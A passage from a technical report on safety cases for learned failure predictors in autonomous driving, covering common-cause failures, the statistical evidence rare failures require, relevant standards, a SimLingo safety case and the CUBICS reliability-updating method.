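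Miao and colleagues say that a contract cannot serve as a monitor, because confirming an error bound on the road would require the true position. However, a monitor can sometimes show that the bound has failed. In the lane example, the next estimate should differ from 0.8 times the current one by at most 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7 metres. A larger difference proves that the perception error or the wind exceeded its limit. But a constant error of 0.9 metres, which takes the car out of its lane in five steps, does not cause a larger difference. A second sensor with independent errors could reveal it.

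The other assumptions have similar limits:

| Assumption | Needed for | Possible sign of a violation | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics with bounded disturbances | All the proofs | The car moves differently from the prediction | Worn brakes, until the car has to stop |
| Valid error bound | Contracts and VISION-SLS | Estimates jump or disagree with another sensor | A constant error |
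| Generator covers the real images | Proofs with a generator | No generated image is close to the real one | A close match that belongs to a different position |
| Error probabilities still apply | Probability tables | More errors than expected, measured with a better sensor | Rare errors, or errors that come in bursts |
| Recorded failures represent future ones | Guarantees on missed hazards for learned predictors | High anomaly scores, or too many missed hazards over many runs | A new kind of failure in familiar-looking images |

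None of these checks can confirm that an assumption holds. When an assumption fails, a contract-based proof gives no estimate of the remaining risk. Watson and colleagues favour probability tables on this point because the tables still give an estimate when perception is poor, provided they describe the conditions the system is in.

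## What an accurate predictor adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the car industry, "safe" means free of unreasonable risk, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for automated vehicles. A predictor's test score is evidence about one component, whereas the safety case makes a claim about the harm that the whole system might cause. The score supports that claim only if several other things are also true.

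### From a test score to a safety claim

A predictor that caught 95% of failures in testing would matter for safety only if the labels recorded harm. Most labels in this report instead record outcomes such as leaving a lane or not finishing a task, so most of the failures the predictor caught could be harmless.

The test also has to resemble the intended use. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers often score a driving network by how closely its planned path matches a recorded one. The survey considers this limited evidence of safe driving, because the network never has to recover from its own mistakes. Testing a predictor only on recordings of careful human drivers has the same weakness, because the recordings don't include the situations that the controller's own driving leads to.

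A catch rate counts all failures equally, so it can be high even when the predictor misses the worst ones. Suppose a car has 1,000 failures, of which 990 are scraped kerbs and 10 are collisions with people. A predictor that catches 960 of the scrapes and none of the collisions has a catch rate of 96%. If a collision with a person is 1,000 times as bad as a scrape, preventing those 960 scrapes reduces the total harm by only about 9%.

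Finally, the alarm has to come early enough, and the fallback has to work from the state the car is in by then. Section 8 described monitors that failed in each of these ways. A test of the predictor covers both requirements only if the designer counts late alarms as misses and lets the fallback take over during the test.

### How a twenty-fold gain shrinks

A controller that fails once in 10,000 hours fails 100 times per million hours. If a monitor catches 95% of these failures and the fallback always works, 5 failures per million hours remain, a 20-fold reduction.

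Now suppose that 10% of real failures have a cause that was absent from the tests and disables both the controller and the monitor, such as dirt on a lens they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Out of 100 failures, the monitor misses all 10 of these and 5% of the other 90. That leaves 14.5 failures, an improvement of only about 7-fold. The next table adds late alarms and an imperfect fallback.

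| Assumptions, each added to those above | Failures left per million hours | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches 95% of failures | 5 | 20-fold |
| 10% of failures have a shared cause | 14.5 | 6.9-fold |
| One alarm in ten comes too late | 23.1 | 4.3-fold |
| Fallback fails after one timely alarm in ten | 30.7 | 3.3-fold |

Raising the predictor's catch rate from 95% to 99% on the failures it was tested on would increase the gain only from 6.9-fold to 9.2-fold, ignoring late alarms and fallback failures. Without the shared cause, the same improvement would increase it from 20-fold to 100-fold. Even a monitor that caught every failure outside the shared cause could not exceed a 10-fold gain. It would be better to leave the catch rate at 95% and add a second type of sensor that catches half of the shared-cause failures, which gives a 10.5-fold gain.

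In many of the designs in this report, the predictor and the controller are likely to share causes of failure. The probes in the third section use the controller's own encoder, so they can't detect anything the encoder discards, and Argus uses the same cameras as the driving network.

If the tests leave out a cause of failure, running more of the same tests will not reveal it. Failures on the road might reveal it, but slowly. A cause behind 10% of failures has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 failures, and at this controller's failure rate, 29 failures would take 290,000 hours of driving.

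### When failure probabilities can be multiplied

The 20-fold figure comes from multiplying the controller's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate. This multiplication is correct by definition, even if the two don't fail independently, as long as the miss rate is the share of the controller's actual failures that the monitor misses. The calculation above was wrong because the 5% miss rate came from a set of failures without the shared cause.

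Independence does matter when the miss rate comes from hazards in general. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why it rarely holds: some situations are difficult for both components. Suppose 90% of drives are in clear weather, where the controller fails on 0.1% of drives and the monitor misses 1% of hazards. The other 10% are in fog, where the controller fails on 5% of drives and the monitor misses 40% of hazards. Averaged over all drives, the controller's failure probability is 0.59% and the monitor's miss rate is 4.9%, and their product is 0.029%. The true probability of an undetected failure is

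0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.20%

or about seven times the product. In general, the probability that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities in a randomly chosen situation. The covariance is positive when the same situations are difficult for both. An engineer can't calculate it from the two averages.

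Testing can't easily establish independence either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could confirm independence for extremely reliable software, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

Littlewood and Rushby found one case in which multiplication is justified. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

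Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one has any fault that could ever make it fail. Both can fail on the same demand only if the complex system fails and the simple one has a fault. Whether the simple system has a fault is fixed by its design, so knowing this would not change the probability that the complex system fails on that demand. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B, even if a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. If p_A is 1/1,000 and engineers are 99% sure that the simple system is faultless, the bound is 1/100,000.

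For a monitor that watches a controller, Littlewood and Rushby add a term for shared parts such as sensors:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

M is the failure rate due to shared parts, F is the controller's failure rate from all other causes, and P is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. In the example above, M is 10 per million hours and F is 90. Even if P is 1 in 1,000, the bound is 10.09 per million hours, so the shared lens limits the improvement to about 10-fold.

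A learned safety predictor can't serve as the simple system. It misses some hazards even in tests, so P is 1 and the bound gives no improvement. The predictor may still help, but its benefit has to be measured as a miss rate on representative failures. A simple rule based on a separate distance sensor, such as braking if anything is within stopping distance, would be a better candidate for a claim of being faultless.

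### Faultless monitors that cause harm

A monitor can work as designed and still make matters worse. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled on 12 May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The stalled aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

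An image-based anomaly score could cause the same problem, because it also rises when a car slides off its usual path. A monitor could then wrongly flag the camera as faulty and discard its images when the car most needs them.

Reducing false alarms can also suppress real warnings. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but another computer discarded its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The condition made the monitor depend on the computers whose failures it was supposed to reveal.

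A safety case therefore has to include the harm from unnecessary interventions too. Suppose the monitor in the worked example stops the car unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a collision. This adds 10 collisions per million hours to the 30.7 failures that remain, which reduces the improvement from 3.3-fold to about 2.5-fold.

### How much evidence rare failures require

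To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses less than 1% of failures, a team needs to test it on 299 independent failures and find that it misses none. This uses the same calculation that gave 59 failures for a 5% miss rate in the sixth section. If the monitor misses one, the team needs 473 in total. A controller that fails once in 10,000 hours would take about 3 million hours to produce 300 failures.

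Showing directly that the whole system is safe takes similar effort. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). For a rate of one failure per million hours, this falls below 5% after about 3 million hours. A single car would have to drive day and night for about 340 years without a failure. The PAC-Bayes bounds in the sixth section have the same difficulty with rare failures.

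Butler and Finelli made this calculation for aircraft software that is allowed a failure probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Littlewood and Rushby consider realistic random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 demands. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged a similar limit in 1993 for software needing ultra-high dependability. The general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing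 at its strictest level, but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Can other evidence replace test hours?

Engineers usually have some evidence to start from. If an earlier version of the system ran for 2 million hours without failure, and the new version is at least as safe, another 1 million hours would be enough. But "at least as safe" is hard to justify for a retrained network, which can fail where the old one succeeded. If the engineers count only a tenth of the old hours, they need 2.8 million new ones.

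A team could also fix each bug when it causes a failure and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted trend, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding just the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

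Another kind of prior evidence is a reason to believe that the system has no faults. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* notes that this belief can help in assessing whether a system will complete its whole lifetime without failing. The belief might be reasonable for a short program that has been mathematically proved correct, but not for a predictor that has already missed hazards in testing.

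Simulation is much faster. A thousand simulators running in parallel would complete 3 million hours in 125 days, and a team can collect 300 failures sooner by starting runs close to danger. But if the simulator doesn't model dirt on the lens, the results provide no evidence about dirty lenses, even if the predictor catches all 300 failures. The mix of failures in simulation also has to match the mix on the road, or the team has to reweight the results. A predictor that catches 99% of failures in clear weather and 60% in fog catches 95% overall if a tenth of the failures occur in fog, but only 80% if half of them do.

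Restricting the operating conditions can remove whole groups of hazards. A car that drives only in daylight, on dry roads and below 30 km/h has fewer ways to fail and needs less distance to stop. The car then has to detect when conditions are outside these limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a method for this, using a self-parking car as an example. A hazard analysis identifies conditions that affect the car's object detector, such as fog and poor lighting. While the car is driving, a probabilistic model combines measurements of these conditions with the detector's own uncertainty to estimate how reliable the detector currently is. The estimate depends on sensors that can measure fog. Tesla's system appears to have failed at this kind of task in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

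Staged deployment starts with a few vehicles and adds more if the results are good. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would reach 3 million hours in 300 days, but each stage exposes people to risks that the previous stage could not rule out. After 30,000 hours without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that failures occur less than once in 10,000 hours on average. A next stage of 300,000 hours could still produce an average of nearly 30 failures. The early stages therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the predictor, such as low speeds or an empty test area.

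### Successful interventions hide the evidence

A monitor's accuracy is also harder to measure when the monitor intervenes, as the eighth section noted for Argus. Suppose a fleet records 500 alarms and 5 crashes without an alarm. The monitor missed 5% of hazards if 95 of the alarms prevented a crash, but 50% if only 5 did, and the recorded outcomes are the same in both cases.

The team can still observe crashes that happen without an alarm, so it can measure how often they occur across the fleet. This rate is more useful for a safety case than the miss rate, but it doesn't separate the monitor's contribution from the controller's. The team therefore can't use it to predict what will happen after replacing either one.

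If the fallback prevents a crash and the team labels that run "safe", retraining teaches the predictor to classify the images before the alarm as safe. The next version may then fail to raise an alarm in the same situation. The team should label such runs "unknown" unless it can establish what would have happened without the fallback.

There are several ways to check whether alarms were justified. Farid and colleagues repeated each stopped flight without the predictor, which is feasible for a small drone in a laboratory. A team can also reconstruct the scene in a simulator and let the controller continue. When failures do little harm, such as dropping a foam block, the monitor can ignore a random tenth of its alarms. If it ignores 50 alarms and 10 of those runs fail, about 20% of all alarms were probably justified.

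### What standards and guidance documents require

Four documents are especially relevant to a learned predictor in a vehicle. AMLAS gives guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems generally, while UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to automated driving. The table describes each document, based on Loba and colleagues and on Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, and lists the consequences for a predictor.

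| Document | Main requirement or recommendation | Consequence for a safety predictor |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Build the safety argument step by step from templates, using the output of each assurance activity | The team derives a required miss rate from the system's hazards before it tests the predictor |
| UL 4600 | Support the claim of safety with a structured argument and evidence | The test score is one piece of evidence and needs an argument that connects it to harm |
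| ISO 21448 | Look for conditions that cause hazards because the system's abilities are insufficient, even though nothing is broken | The team searches for conditions, such as glare, that defeat the controller, the predictor or both |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Develop a structured safety argument for AI in road vehicles over the whole life cycle | The team revises the argument after retraining and after failures in use |

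None of these requirements is simply a minimum AUROC or F1 score. Loba and colleagues note that international regulation also requires a safety argument before an automated vehicle can receive type approval.

Loba and colleagues want engineers to develop the safety argument together with the system, starting at the concept stage, instead of writing it at the end of development, as is common. Engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they already have, a bias that has contributed to serious accidents in aviation and elsewhere. This bias is a risk with predictors because an AUROC is easy to compute from existing recordings, whereas evidence about the fallback or a shared lens takes separate experiments. A team that started the argument early would discover that it needed a second sensor before it had designed the car around one camera.

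### A safety case for SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) drafts part of a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that drives a simulated car using a camera and follows written instructions. A passenger can tell such a system to do something dangerous, such as reversing toward a pedestrian, which is a hazard that ordinary self-driving cars lack.

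Yu and colleagues' method, RAISE, starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard automotive procedure that rates each hazard by its severity, likelihood and how well people can control it. They list five functions of SimLingo and nine driving situations, including overtaking, changing lanes and reversing. They then work out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each situation, and add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the instruction is safe.

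The results fill in two reusable argument templates. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Engineers replace the placeholders with details of their own system and divide each claim into smaller ones until they can support each one with evidence. A claim without evidence is a gap in the safety case.

The two templates correspond to a predictor's two kinds of error. A missed hazard can lead the car to follow a dangerous instruction, and a false alarm can make it refuse a safe one. A car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim but not the second. Yu and colleagues justify the second claim partly on the grounds that the car would otherwise collect penalty points in the simulator. On a real road, safety would also justify it, because refusing an instruction to clear a junction can be dangerous.

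Yu and colleagues leave the handling of uncertainty and of inconsistent perception to future work, and a safety predictor could help with both. Suppose a team adds one that estimates whether an instructed overtaking manoeuvre will end in a collision. If the safety chance is too low, the car stays behind the vehicle in front. An argument that this makes overtaking acceptably safe would need at least these claims:

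| Claim | Evidence needed | Does a high test score provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The safety labels cover the harm that overtaking can cause | Comparison of the labels with the hazard analysis | No |
| The predictor misses less than 1% of collisions while overtaking | At least 299 independent failures, none missed | Yes, if the test was this large |
| The tested failures represent those in use | Records of traffic, weather and instructions in use | No |
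| The alarm comes while the car can still drop back | Alarm times compared with the last safe moment to abort | Only if late alarms count as misses |
| Dropping back is safe | Tests of the fallback from the states in which alarms occur | No |
| No common cause disables both SimLingo and the predictor | Analysis of shared parts, and tests with deliberate faults | No |
| The car still accepts safe instructions to overtake | False-alarm rate in ordinary traffic | Yes, if the test included such traffic |

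The claim about shared causes would be hard to support if the predictor used SimLingo's camera and internal features. Giving the predictor its own radar would help with dirt and glare, but the predictor and SimLingo could still make the same mistake if both learned from the same simulated traffic.

The argument would also apply only to simulation. Yu and colleagues state in the safety case that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Before applying the argument to a real car, a team would have to show that failures in CARLA resemble those on the road.

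### Updating the estimates in operation

CUBICS, the method that Herd and colleagues propose, updates a component's estimated reliability as new data arrive. It keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as a clear day or a rainy night, because one overall average can hide a weakness. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 50%. CUBICS also reports an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as data accumulate. If the system is 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

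Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on an object detector and a large set of driving images. The table shows how well the detector found people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

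The overall average does not show the low rate in fog. At 25%, that rate is far below the average, although Herd and colleagues use the foggy case as an example of apparently adequate performance with too little data. Even with only 22 people, the same formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 44%. The true range may be wider because several of these people may have been in the same image.

CUBICS combines the estimates, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. If a fleet drove 80% of the time on clear days and 20% in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector's expected success rate would be 57%. A team could then forbid driving in fog or collect more data in those conditions.

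The same method could track a safety predictor's catch rate, but it would need far more failures than are usually available. Combining SimLingo's nine driving situations with three kinds of weather gives 27 cases. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every case would take about 8,000 failures in total.

Data collection is also harder for a safety predictor than for an object detector. Herd and colleagues suggest running a component in shadow mode, where the system records its outputs but does not act on them. This suits an object detector, because a person can check later whether the image contained a pedestrian, whoever was driving. But if a human drives while a safety predictor runs in shadow mode, the outcome depends on the human's actions, so it can't confirm a prediction about the controller. The controller therefore has to drive while the data is collected, with some other protection against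 its failures.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge further limits. CUBICS gives old and new data equal weight, so it reacts slowly to change. If a predictor caught 990 of 1,000 failures before a camera was replaced and only 50 of 100 afterwards, the estimate would still be 94%. CUBICS also counts a missed pedestrian directly in front of the car the same as one far away. It covers only the situations engineers have listed, so a shared cause nobody has thought of would have no estimate of its own.
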